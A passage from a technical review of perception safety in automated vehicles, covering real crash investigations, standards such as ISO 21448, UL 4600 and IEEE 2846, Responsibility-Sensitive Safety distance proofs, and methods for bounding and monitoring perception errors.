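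| Waymo, Phoenix, May 2024 | A utility pole stands beside the driving surface of an alley | Perception underestimates the harm from hitting the pole, and the map lacks a road edge | A low damage score for the pole | Hits the pole while pulling over |
| Tesla, nine crashes under investigation | Glare, fog or dust | Suspected loss of camera performance | Unpublished | Unpublished |

### Tempe: detected for 5.6 seconds

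The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Uber's test car first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (70 km/h), so she was roughly 110 metres away when it detected her. With a one-second reaction and braking at 5 m/s², the car would have needed about 60 metres to stop.

The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle. Each time, the tracker discarded her earlier positions. Without that history, the software treated her as stationary or assumed that she was moving along the neighbouring lane. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

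By then the car could no longer steer around her. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding to such an emergency, to prevent needless braking after false alarms. The human operator, who was supposed to take over, had been looking at her phone. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's emergency brake during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its brake prevented the collision in 17 of them.

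A test that measured only the two error rates UL 4600 calls for, missed objects and ghost objects, would have counted Herzberg as detected. An analyst who applied the guide word "unstable" to an object's class and followed the effect through the tracker might have found the problem. A test on a closed track with someone pushing a bicycle across the road might also have found it. The one-second delay needed its own hazard analysis, because a measure against false alarms can also delay braking for a real person.

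The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later replayed the sensor recordings through revised software, which began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. Engineers can usually make software avoid a crash they already know about, so the replay shows that Uber's engineers fixed this weakness but not that they would have found it before the crash.

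### San Francisco: when pulling over is dangerous

In the Cruise collision, a human driver hit a pedestrian first and threw her in front of the driverless car. The car braked but struck her at about 19 mph. According to the technical investigation that Cruise commissioned, its software misclassified the impact as a side collision. Her legs were still in a camera's view, but the software neither classified nor tracked her. The car then tried to leave the traffic lane and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

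Pulling over was the hazardous behaviour in this crash, although it is a sensible response to many collisions. An analysis that treated it only as a safety measure would therefore have missed the danger. Developers could have found this under clause 6 of ISO 21448 by asking what happens if the car moves when it should stay still. Under clause 7, they would then have had to ask what could hide a person from the sensors after a collision.

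In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stopped after similar collisions. The pedestrian's position was extremely unusual, but developers could have started the analysis from the possibility of a person under the car, without imagining the whole sequence of events.

### Phoenix: the same pickup, twice

Waymo's software detected the pickup behind the tow truck but predicted its motion wrongly. A few minutes after the first Waymo car hit the pickup, a second one hit it while the tow truck was still pulling it. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled the software in its 444 vehicles.

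The usual test distances are calculated on the assumption that events are independent. The second collision contradicts that assumption, because two cars with the same software met the same triggering condition within minutes of each other. An ontology of road users might have included towed vehicles, but it would have exposed the weakness only if someone had also varied the direction and angle of towing.

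According to Waymo's recall filing, the car could hit the pole only if perception assigned the pole a low damage score, the map lacked a hard road edge, and the pole was in the car's intended path. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles to correct the scoring and the map. A team that tested perception and the map separately might have judged each weakness tolerable. In ISO 21448's terms, these were multiple-point insufficiencies, which developers can find only by analysing the elements together.

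A third recall shows why developers must also test their repairs. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because they could illegally pass stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations after Waymo updated the software. In the incident that first drew the regulator's attention, the car stopped and then drove around the bus, so a failure to detect the bus cannot fully explain the violation.

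### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating crashes of Teslas using Full Self-Driving, which a human has to supervise. The investigation began in October 2024 with about 2.4 million cars and four crashes in poor visibility, according to 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reposted report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Electrek, reports that by July 2026 the investigation covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In these crashes, glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' view.

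The case has reached engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes an investigation or seeks a recall. It appeared to still be open in early December 2026.

According to 快科技, NHTSA has demanded everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", including messages and test records. Tesla announced in 2021 that it was removing the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y. The title alone doesn't establish what Tesla knew, but if the document shows that engineers knew of situations in which radar would have prevented crashes, the company had already identified the triggering conditions. Under ISO 21448, a team in that position has to modify the function, restrict it or show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

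NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change to Tesla's warning for degraded system performance, which turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. In a supervised system, this warning matters as much as the camera, because the safety argument relies on the driver noticing when the system's perception has degraded.

Other investigations show how hard it is to identify perception errors from outside. In October 2025, NHTSA began examining 58 reports of traffic violations by Teslas, according to Xinhua. In six crashes, a car had entered a junction on red and collided with another vehicle. Some owners complained that the system did not recognise traffic lights correctly. But a car can run a red light because its perception missed the light or because its planner responded wrongly, and the reports do not show which happened.

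In July 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year-old investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). SMIRK's developers had rated unnecessary braking as potentially fatal and almost impossible for the driver to control. The two judgements are compatible, since SMIRK's rating concerns the worst outcome and NHTSA's finding concerns the harm that investigators could demonstrate. But a developer choosing a tolerable rate of false alarms could justify very different rates depending on which judgement they used.

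### Would the standards have prevented these crashes?

We can describe all of these events in SOTIF's vocabulary, but this is weak evidence that SOTIF would have prevented them. The category of functional insufficiency is broad enough to include almost any dangerous behaviour that does not result from a fault, so being able to classify crashes this way afterwards does not help developers predict which ones will occur.

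Hindsight also makes the search look easier than it was. Before the crash that killed Herzberg, "person pushing a bicycle at night" would have been one of hundreds of combinations of posture, lighting and weather, and a team could have tested many of the others first. Even if a team had run this test, the software might have passed because its classification happened to remain stable that evening.

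Uber could not have followed ISO 21448 or UL 4600 in 2018, because neither had been published, even provisionally. Cruise and Waymo could have used both, but public accounts of their crashes do not show which required analyses the companies had done or what the results were. Following the standards more carefully might have helped a company that had never considered that a person could be under the car. If the company had considered this but judged it too rare to matter, the standards would have helped only if an assessor had challenged that judgement.

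The Tempe crash is the strongest case for a benefit from systematic hazard analysis with independent review. The NTSB found weaknesses in how Uber assessed risk and supervised its operators, and such an analysis directly addresses the weaknesses in risk assessment. The benefit is much less certain for the towed pickup, because someone would have had to anticipate a vehicle being towed in an unusual way.

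### The missing evidence

Above all, outsiders lack a published safety case for a vehicle in service that includes the test results, the assumptions and the assessor's objections. SMIRK's safety case is complete but covers a simulated car on an almost empty road, while the Apollo audit examined real software without access to the developer's internal evidence. AWARD's *Safety and SOTIF Assessment Report* is a public assessment of an automated vehicle. It includes hazard ratings, test scenarios for a proving ground and an evaluation of safety goals such as collision avoidance, but evidence from a proving ground cannot replace evidence from everyday traffic.

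Liability is one reason for this scarcity. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners highly reluctant to be named on anything that might imply responsibility, even though SMIRK was never meant for a real car. The researchers solved this by obscuring who had contributed what and adding disclaimers. A company that sells cars has far more to lose if a plaintiff's lawyer finds a known weakness in its safety case.

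The crash records also don't show how far the cars drove in glare, fog and dust with the system switched on. Without that distance, nine crashes among 3.2 million Teslas could indicate a high or a low risk, and nobody can calculate a crash rate to compare with an acceptance criterion or with human drivers in the same conditions.

It would be even more useful to compare vehicles whose developers followed the standards with vehicles whose developers did not. Developers don't receive a certificate for conforming to UL 4600, so researchers would first have to find out which vehicles belong in each group. They would also have to separate the effect of the standard from that of the company, because a company that conforms voluntarily may be more careful in other ways.

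Such a comparison would also need about 640 crashes in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in the crash rate at the usual 5% significance level, assuming two fleets that drive the same distance and differ only in whether they follow the standard. In a cheaper experiment, organisers would give several teams the same detector after identifying some of its weaknesses, such as a tendency to miss road workers. Half the teams would follow ISO 21448, half would use their usual methods, and the organisers would count the known weaknesses each team found.

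## What does a proof about the planner guarantee when perception can be wrong?

In Tempe, Uber's car kept going because its software predicted, almost until the crash, that Elaine Herzberg would stay out of its path. Better braking rules would not have helped as long as the software made that prediction. A planner is still easier to reason about than a detector. Because it works with positions and speeds instead of pixels, engineers can specify exactly what it must do and prove that a car obeying those rules never causes certain collisions. But the proofs assume that the positions and speeds are correct, and the planner gets them only from perception's object list, which can be wrong.

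### The safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, set out the best-known rules of this kind, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They aim to prove that a car never causes a crash. They don't try to prove that it is never in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbours swerve into it.

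RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, including not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where the view is limited. The rule about the car in front gives a minimum distance:

*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The table defines the symbols and gives example values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
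|---|---|---|
| *v* | Speed of the following car | 20 m/s |
| *u* | Speed of the lead car | 20 m/s |
| *ρ* | Longest time the following car takes to respond | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Hardest acceleration of the following car during that time | 2 m/s² |
| *b* | Braking that the following car achieves at least | 4 m/s² |
| *B* | Hardest braking of the lead car | 8 m/s² |

With these values, *d* is 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. The first three terms add up to the distance the following car covers while responding and then braking to a stop, and the 25 metres subtracted is the distance the lead car covers while braking to a stop.

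The theorem guarantees that the following car does not hit the lead car if the gap exceeds *d* at the start and both cars keep within certain limits. The lead car must not reverse or brake harder than *B*. The following car must not accelerate harder than *a* during its response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until it stops.

To prove this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the lead car brakes at *B* and the following car accelerates at *a* before braking at only *b*. Because the lead car brakes harder, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so checking those two moments is enough. Induction then extends the result to a whole drive, because the following car begins each response while the gap is still just sufficient.

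*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, and proves that cars in a lane do not collide if they follow the RSS rules. An algebra mistake is therefore very unlikely, and the open questions are about the assumptions.

The minimum distance depends on values that somebody has to choose. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes a set of values with the same three acceleration and braking rates but a response time of 0.3 seconds, which reduces the minimum distance to 34.1 metres. If *B* were infinite, the planner would have to treat every car ahead as stationary and keep 65.4 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because a high *B* makes the assumption safer but blocks traffic. They also suggest different values for wet roads, ice and snow. The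 car then has to recognise ice, so even the choice of *b* can depend on perception.

A proof for a whole car would need more than this theorem. Hasuo points out that engineers would have to show that the planner always follows the rules, which is hard if it uses numerical optimisation and machine learning. They would also need a proven rule for every driving scenario. As a workaround, he describes a simple switch that lets a complex planner drive while the RSS conditions hold and otherwise hands control to a simple braking controller. Engineers then need to verify only the switch and the braking controller. But if the switch uses the same object list as the planner, neither can account for a car missing from that list.

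### A correct theorem and a wrong distance

Suppose the true gap is 38 metres and perception overestimates it by 10%. The planner receives a value of 41.8 metres, which exceeds the required 40.4, so it treats the gap as safe although it is 2.4 metres too short. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply because its first condition is false.

If the lead car now brakes at 8 m/s², and the following car accelerates for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s², they collide at about 16 km/h. Braking at 4.2 m/s² would have prevented the collision, and most cars can brake much harder. The margin between *b* and the car's real braking ability will compensate for many small errors. The proof doesn't account for that margin, so a team that relies on the margin needs a separate argument for it.

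A 10% error is realistic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it feasible to locate a vehicle 150 metres away to within 10%, or 15 metres, but not to within 10 centimetres with reasonably priced sensors. They argue that measurement errors rarely matter for safety because a car that drives comfortably stays far from the minimum distance. This is plausible on an open road but less so in dense traffic, where leaving much more than the minimum encourages other drivers to cut in.

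Errors in speed also affect the gap the planner calculates. If the lead car is travelling at 18 m/s and perception reports 20 m/s, the planner calculates a gap of 40.4 metres when the car needs 45.1. If the lead car is missing from the object list, the planner has no gap to check.

### What IEEE 2846 standardises

IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, deals with assumptions such as the value of *B*. According to an IEEE overview (2022), human drivers plan for "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour by others, not the worst imaginable. The standard defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. For a set of common scenarios, it lists which properties of other road users' motion a safety model has to bound.

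For a vehicle following another, the model must include an upper limit on the lead vehicle's braking. For a pedestrian crossing the road, it needs limits on speed, reaction time and how fast the pedestrian can change direction. The standard also covers road users who may be hidden behind a bus or building.

The list does not set the values. IEEE's overview quotes a German regulation that lets developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using 10 m/s² instead of 8 in the example raises the minimum distance from 40.4 to 45.4 metres. For pedestrians, the studies IEEE reviewed give speeds from an average of 1.5 m/s on a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for running. A planner that assumed that pedestrians anywhere might run at 12.4 m/s would hardly move in a city. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to choose and validate the values.

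IEEE 2846 explicitly places perception errors "out of scope", according to the scope statement on its working group's page, *WG*. An amendment completed in 2025 keeps this exclusion. The overview nevertheless presents IEEE 2846 as the only standard that provides a framework for acceptable risk. That claim is too strong, because even if a developer chooses every limit well, the planner can still fail to account for a pedestrian that perception missed.

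ISO 21448 also covers the verification of sensing and of planning in separate clauses, and its Annex D.1 gives guidance on driving policy, the rules by which the car chooses its manoeuvres. If the planning team tests with perfect object lists and the perception team reports an average error, both can pass without anyone checking whether the planner tolerates perception errors.

### Joining the proof to an error rate

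A proof that depends on assumptions is a conditional guarantee. To combine it with test results, suppose that the theorem excludes a collision whenever all its assumptions hold. Every such collision must then involve a failed assumption, so

P(collision) ≤ P(at least one assumption fails)

If the proof relies on several assumptions, their failure probabilities can be added even if the assumptions aren't independent. The sum may overstate the risk that at least one assumption fails, but it never understates it. In a UL 4600 safety case, the proof would support the claim about the planner, and each assumption would become a claim that needs its own evidence.

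Suppose a car has 100 encounters an hour in which a wrong distance could matter, and the target is one collision in ten million hours. If perception gets the whole allowance, it can violate its assumption in only one of a billion encounters:

10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 encounters per hour = 10⁻⁹ per encounter

By the zero-failure rule, a team would need about three billion error-free test encounters to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. If each car met 100 encounters an hour, a thousand cars would have to drive day and night for almost three and a half years. The proof about the planner does not reduce the amount of testing needed.

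The proof does remove the need to test the planner's rule statistically. The theorem covers every combination of speeds and gaps, including ones that no test car has met, and remains valid when the perception network changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give this as a main reason to prefer a proof. Other drivers react to what the planner does, so old recordings can't show how a new planner would have fared, and anyone relying on statistics alone would have to start testing again after each change.

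The inequality is also pessimistic, because most violations are harmless. If the lead car brakes hard in only one of 10,000 encounters in which the distance is wrong, the team could tolerate a wrong distance in one encounter in 100,000 and would need only about 300,000 error-free encounters. But it would also need evidence for the factor of 10,000, which depends on traffic and doesn't follow from the theorem. The factor could be much smaller when perception is poor. In heavy spray, for instance, hard braking and misjudged distances may both be more common.

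A system can also be designed to depend less on perception. In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska designed a train controller as a thought experiment and assessed it against UL 4600. They kept conventional control functions strictly separate from AI-based ones and modelled the conventional core formally. The signalling system sets how far the train may travel, so the train doesn't have to work this out by detecting other trains. It still needs to detect obstacles on the track, and they limited the design to freight trains, metros and trams because they expected reliable obstacle detection only up to 120 km/h. Cars have no signalling system that reserves the road ahead, so most of the information an RSS planner needs has to come from perception.

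### Why test results rarely match the assumption

A theorem typically needs a limit that holds in every case, such as "the reported distance is never more than 10% too long", but tests of perception typically produce averages. Suppose distance errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3%. The reported distance is then more than 10% too long in about one measurement in 2,300. Reducing this to one in a billion would require a standard deviation below 1.7%. The bell curve would also have to be accurate for errors so rare that no test set is likely to contain any.

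Perception teams measure errors per frame, but the proof's assumption about perception has to hold throughout an encounter. Because errors cluster, it is hard to convert between per-frame and per-encounter rates.

Engineers can account for some of these errors in the theorem. If the detector never loses the lead car for more than 0.3 seconds, they can add 0.3 seconds to the response time, which raises the minimum distance from 40.4 to 50.0 metres. The theorem then covers short gaps in detection, provided that no later gap interrupts the braking. The engineers must then show that longer gaps are rare enough, but they can test this directly.

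The planner also affects the sensor data that perception receives. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose validating sensing on recordings of human drivers, because they expect any reasonable way of driving to change the sensor data only slightly. This may not hold for a planner that keeps 40 metres from the car ahead, since the gap leaves more room for other cars to cut in. Suppose the detector misjudges the distance in one of 1,000 cut-ins and almost never otherwise. If cut-ins make up 1% of encounters in the human recordings but 5% for the automated car, the error rate on the road is about five times the rate in the tests. Changing the planner's minimum distance can therefore weaken the evidence about the detector, even if the detector itself is unchanged.

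### RSS's own answer to sensing errors

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a probabilistic requirement for sensing, which they call "probably approximately correct" (PAC), a term from learning theory. Let *Q*(*s*, *m*) measure how good manoeuvre *m* is in the true scene *s*. If *m*′ is the manoeuvre that the planner chooses from the perceived scene, and *m*\* is the best one for the true scene, sensing has to satisfy

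P[*Q*(*s*, *m*′) ≥ *Q*(*s*, *m*\*) − *ε*] ≥ 1 − *δ*

In words, the probability that the chosen manoeuvre is worse than the best one by more than *ε* is at most *δ*. This measures a perception error by its effect on the planner. In one of the paper's examples, perception places a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead 5 metres from its true position. The error is only about 3% of the distance, but it can determine whether the vehicle appears to be on the roadside or in the car's lane, and therefore whether the car brakes.

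Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the requirement for comfort. The probability is an average over recorded scenes, and *Q* rates the quality of the ride. Meeting the requirement therefore doesn't establish that the true gap exceeds *d*, so it doesn't connect perception to the theorem.

For safety, they rely on three separate sensing systems and a majority vote. Suppose each system judges a dangerous situation safe with probability at most *p*, and a safe situation dangerous with probability at most *p*. Suppose also that any two systems make the same kind of mistake together at most *c* times as often as they would if they were independent. Then the probability that the vote is wrong is at most 6*cp*². With *p* = 10⁻⁵ and *c* = 1, this gives 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets their goal of fewer than one such mistake in a billion hours. They conclude that on the order of 10⁵ hours of data would be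 enough, instead of 10⁹.

The result is very sensitive to *c*. If 1% of each system's mistakes coincide with the same mistake in another system, *c* is 1,000 and the bound is 600 times the goal. Tests of around 100,000 hours can't rule this out, because a given pair would fail together only about once in ten million hours. The case for a small *c* therefore rests on how the sensors work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that in fog, a camera tends to miss objects while a lidar tends to report phantom ones, so the two rarely make the same kind of mistake. But dense fog impairs both sensors, so both can miss the same car.

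### Planning for every credible scene

In his 2019 slides, *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, Czarnecki objects that the RSS distance rule "assumes perfect perception". He presents a remedy, PURSS (perceptual uncertainty aware RSS), which he, Salay and four colleagues published as *PURSS* (2020).

PURSS first defines a perception error as potentially dangerous if RSS permits an action in the perceived scene that it forbids in the true scene. Reading a distance as 41.8 metres instead of 38 is such an error, because the planner may then keep its speed when it should respond.

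Perception then reports a set of credible scenes instead of one. A distance becomes an interval, and an uncertain class becomes a broader one, such as "obstruction in the lane" instead of "moving vehicle". The planner can choose only actions that are safe in every scene in the set. The table applies this to the example, with both cars reported at 20 m/s.

| What perception can guarantee about the lead car | Smallest reported gap that the planner can accept |
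|---|---|
| Exact distance and speed | 40.4 m |
| Distance at most 10% too long | 44.4 m |
| The same, and true speed at least 18 m/s | 49.6 m |
| The same distance limit, but the object may be stationary | 71.9 m |

Under the rule in the second row, the car with a reported gap of 41.8 metres would respond, and the theorem would apply again. However, the car would have to keep a longer gap, especially long if perception can't tell a moving vehicle from a stationary object. Czarnecki notes that even ordinary RSS makes cars more cautious than human drivers, for example when merging.

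PURSS still needs a statistical claim that the set contains the true scene often enough. In Czarnecki's example, perception has to tell whether something obstructs the lane, and locate it to within 5 centimetres, with an error probability of 10⁻⁹. It can distinguish a vehicle from a static obstacle less reliably, with an error probability of 10⁻⁴ for 90% of the time. He doesn't specify whether these probabilities apply per frame, encounter or hour. At ten frames a second, applying them per frame rather than per hour changes the requirement by a factor of 36,000. He concludes that developers could not yet assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires, and recommends using it to anticipate risks further ahead.

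Such requirements depend closely on the planner. In another example, Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* requires perception to detect pedestrians on the road within 10 metres in at most half a second, with a miss probability of at most 10⁻⁹ and a position error of at most 0.5 metres. For a car that brakes at 5 m/s² and allows for the position error, this is enough to stop in time only at speeds up to about 27 km/h. One worked example in RSS requires a clearance of 0.5 metres from a standing pedestrian, and the permitted position error could use up all of it.

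Missed objects are the hardest case for PURSS. If the detector might have missed a pedestrian anywhere, every credible set includes a scene with someone directly in front of the car, and the only safe action is to stop. To drive at all, the planner has to exclude such scenes, so the developer must again show that the detector almost never misses anyone. Hoss and colleagues describe a related method that measures how much worse the possible harm becomes when the planner acts on a wrong scene. The method's case study covers only classification errors and leaves missed objects and wrong positions or speeds to later work.

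Other researchers treat the size of the error as something engineers can adjust. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (2021) adds a stated error to a model of the controller, modifies the controller to tolerate it, and analyses the largest error the controller can be made to tolerate. In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (2022), Bernhard, Hart and colleagues enlarge the RSS distance until the chance that it is too short falls below a chosen limit.

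A probabilistic margin can look sufficient when it is too small. Suppose the error in the measured distance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.2 metres. A margin of 3.7 metres makes the gap too short in one case in 1,000, and 7.2 metres makes it too short in one in a billion. Roughly doubling the margin reduces the risk a millionfold, but only if the normal distribution also describes the rarest errors. A detector that occasionally measures the distance to the wrong vehicle could be off by 30 metres.

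### From missed frames to a crash rate

In their "missing link" safety case, Salay and colleagues combine a conditional guarantee with measured error rates. In their case study, a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h is guaranteed not to hit it if the detector misses the vehicle in fewer than 14 frames. They derive this guarantee from physics and simulation, not a formal proof, and assume the rest of the car works as designed.

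They then estimated how often a lidar detector misses at least 14 frames in an approach, which lasts at most 55 frames. They tested the detector on lidar scans from KITTI, a public driving dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe, and treated crowded scenes separately.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
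| Upper limit after allowing for sample size | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting limit on 14 or more misses per approach | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Weighting the two kinds of scene by how often they occur gives a limit of about one dangerous approach in 10,000. Salay and colleagues conservatively assume that every dangerous approach ends in a crash and that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every junction, or every 500 metres. At 40 km/h, this comes to about one crash every 125 hours, roughly 80,000 times the target rate of one every ten million hours.

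Nearly 90% of the limit comes from crowded scenes, although the detector performed slightly better in them, because there were only 67 crowded frames. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured miss rate, the overall limit would fall almost ninefold. The team can use this calculation to decide what data to collect next, which it could not do with an average score. If the team retrains the detector, it can keep the structure of the argument and recalculate only the claims that depend on the network.

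The calculation treats misses in different frames as independent, and Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong for unusual cars. If the detector misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000 in every frame of the approach, the dangerous pattern occurs in at least one in 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated limit. The limit is then too low, even though the arithmetic is correct. A team could fix this by treating unusual vehicles as a separate class, but it would first have to know which vehicles the detector is likely to miss.

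### Contracts between perception and control

Recent research tries to state the assumption about perception precisely enough to use in a proof and to test. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a "perception contract", which specifies what perception might output in each true situation. A contract is valid only if it includes everything the real perception system outputs, at least in the relevant part of the environment, and the car remains safe whichever permitted output it receives. Earlier work built such contracts from data for camera-based lane keeping and automated landing.

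For the following car, a contract could state that the reported gap is at most 10% too long. If the planner requires a reported gap of at least 44.4 metres, this proves that the true gap is at least about 40.4 metres. The contract can be looser where errors do no harm. When the true gap is 150 metres, even a large overestimate is safe. Underestimates can cause needless braking but can't make this car hit the one ahead. Engineers can therefore derive the contract from the errors the planner can tolerate, instead of requiring the same accuracy everywhere.

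The proof covers the second condition, but whether the real network stays within the contract remains an empirical question. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) criticises some earlier methods for merely assuming that their perception models covered the real system's behaviour. It instead uses data to build a model that is conservative with high probability, and applies it to an emergency braking system. A program called a model checker can then calculate how likely the modelled car is to crash.

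*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction to set limits on perception errors. In the basic form, engineers collect the errors from *n* test runs. If a new run comes from the same conditions, the probability that its error exceeds the largest of these is at most 1/(*n* + 1), even if the errors don't follow a bell curve. The paper lets the limits vary with the situation, then uses reachability analysis to calculate every state the system could reach within a set time if the errors stay within those limits. If none of these states is unsafe, the system is safe for that period with the stated probability.

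The method avoids guessing at rare errors, but it still needs data. With 999 runs it can support a probability of one in 1,000, while one in a billion would require about a billion runs. The runs also have to resemble future driving, so the limit may not hold if the planner changes or if the car drives in winter and the runs include no winter data.

*ScenicProver* (2025) divides a system into parts, each with its own contract, so that engineers can prove some contracts, test others and combine the results. In two example systems, this gave a stronger result than testing alone with the same number of tests, under assumptions that the paper describes as reasonable. The approach saves the most testing where a proof can replace tests of the planner or the vehicle's motion, and less for the network, which engineers still have to test.

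Lane keeping, landing and emergency braking are also favourable cases. The presence of a lane, a runway or a vehicle ahead is known in advance, and a contract can limit the error in measuring it. A city street, however, contains an unknown number of road users. If a pedestrian is missing from the object list, there is no measured position whose error a contract could limit, so the contract would have to state directly that the detector misses no road user relevant to the planner. Testing that contract requires a definition of "pedestrian" and someone to label the true scene. This brings back the problem that the proof about the planner had avoided, which is the lack of a specification.

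## What do the standards ask for once the vehicle is driving?

Neither a proof nor a test programme can rule out that a detector will miss someone on the road, so developers also have to plan for errors in service. The car has to detect within seconds that its object list is doubtful, and slow down or stop. Over months, the developer also has to identify any claims in the safety case that were wrong, and correct the car, the claims or both.

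Clause 8 of ISO 21448 covers restrictions that developers set during development and the vehicle applies while driving, such as a lower speed in glare. Clause 13, new in the 2022 edition, covers observation in the field. ISO/PAS 8800 covers both in clause 14, whose topics range from "technical safety measures" to field data, retraining and re-approval, according to the contents list published by ISO.

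### Noticing doubtful perception

Engineers can check perception from several sides while the car drives.

| Check | Example of an alarm | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Glare saturates a third of the camera image | A clear image that the network misreads |
| Comparison of sensors | The lidar reports an obstacle where the camera reports none | An object that both miss in dense fog |
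| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | The image resembles nothing in the training data | A pedestrian in an ordinary scene whom the network misses |
| Plausibility over time | A pedestrian 20 metres ahead vanishes between two frames | A pedestrian who was never on the list |

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a general technical report that ISO/PAS 8800 adapts to road vehicles, covers similar measures, including redundancy and mechanisms that detect a problem and switch to another component. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) divides a monitor into guards for the environment, the health of the learned component and its behaviour. The safety case then has to justify why this combination of guards is sufficient.

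Detecting unfamiliar inputs is the least settled of these checks. The simplest method uses the network's own confidence score, on the assumption that it drops when the image is unfamiliar. Other methods calculate how far an image, or the network's internal response to it, lies from the training data. Both approaches need a threshold for raising an alarm. With a threshold that accepts 99% of ordinary images, a camera at ten frames a second produces a false alarm about every ten seconds, so the car can react only to alarms that persist. Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of error, because the network may recognise a pedestrian in a carnival costume and miss one in a grey coat.

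How a vehicle responds to its monitor's alarm matters as much as the alarm. SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, ignored a road worker because its monitor classified him as unfamiliar. A driverless car should instead treat an unfamiliar object as a reason for caution.

The mildest response is to slow down. With one second of reaction time and braking at 5 m/s², cutting the speed from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the stopping distance from about 33 to 15 metres. If conditions fall outside the ODD, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over or stopping in its lane. The manoeuvre can also be dangerous, as the Cruise collision showed.

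*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* works through the argument for an automated truck that must not drive in heavy snow. The developer has to show that the truck measures snowfall correctly, that it recognises when the limit has been passed, and that it then carries out the required manoeuvre. The paper's starting template lacks the last claim. The snowfall claim depends on perception, so the restriction works only as well as the truck can recognise snow.

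### A monitor built from a formal rule

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a plausibility monitor called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), meant to catch errors that a network makes with high confidence and without an error message.

The engineers begin with a rule that a computer can check, which "detect pedestrians reliably" is not. Yang and Wang write their rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured values may change over time. One example is:

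always [(distance < 30 m and object is a pedestrian) → within 0.1 s, confidence > 0.8]

Engineers derive such rules from the hazard analysis and stress-test them in simulation with sensor dropouts, rain, fog and glare. If a rule raises false alarms, they adjust its thresholds. A program then translates the rule into code that keeps recent frames in memory and rechecks the rule with each new frame. In the car, the code reads the detector's labels, distances and confidence scores. A violation triggers a response that the engineers chose and verified in advance, and the car stores the data for them to study.

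Yang and Wang tested a monitor with YOLOv4, a widely used object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA. Their rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the processor time the detector used.

In 100 ordinary runs, the monitor raised no false alarms. In another 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures. In one of them, the car turned into a low sun and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor had stored the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could register that someone close to the car had disappeared without leaving the area.

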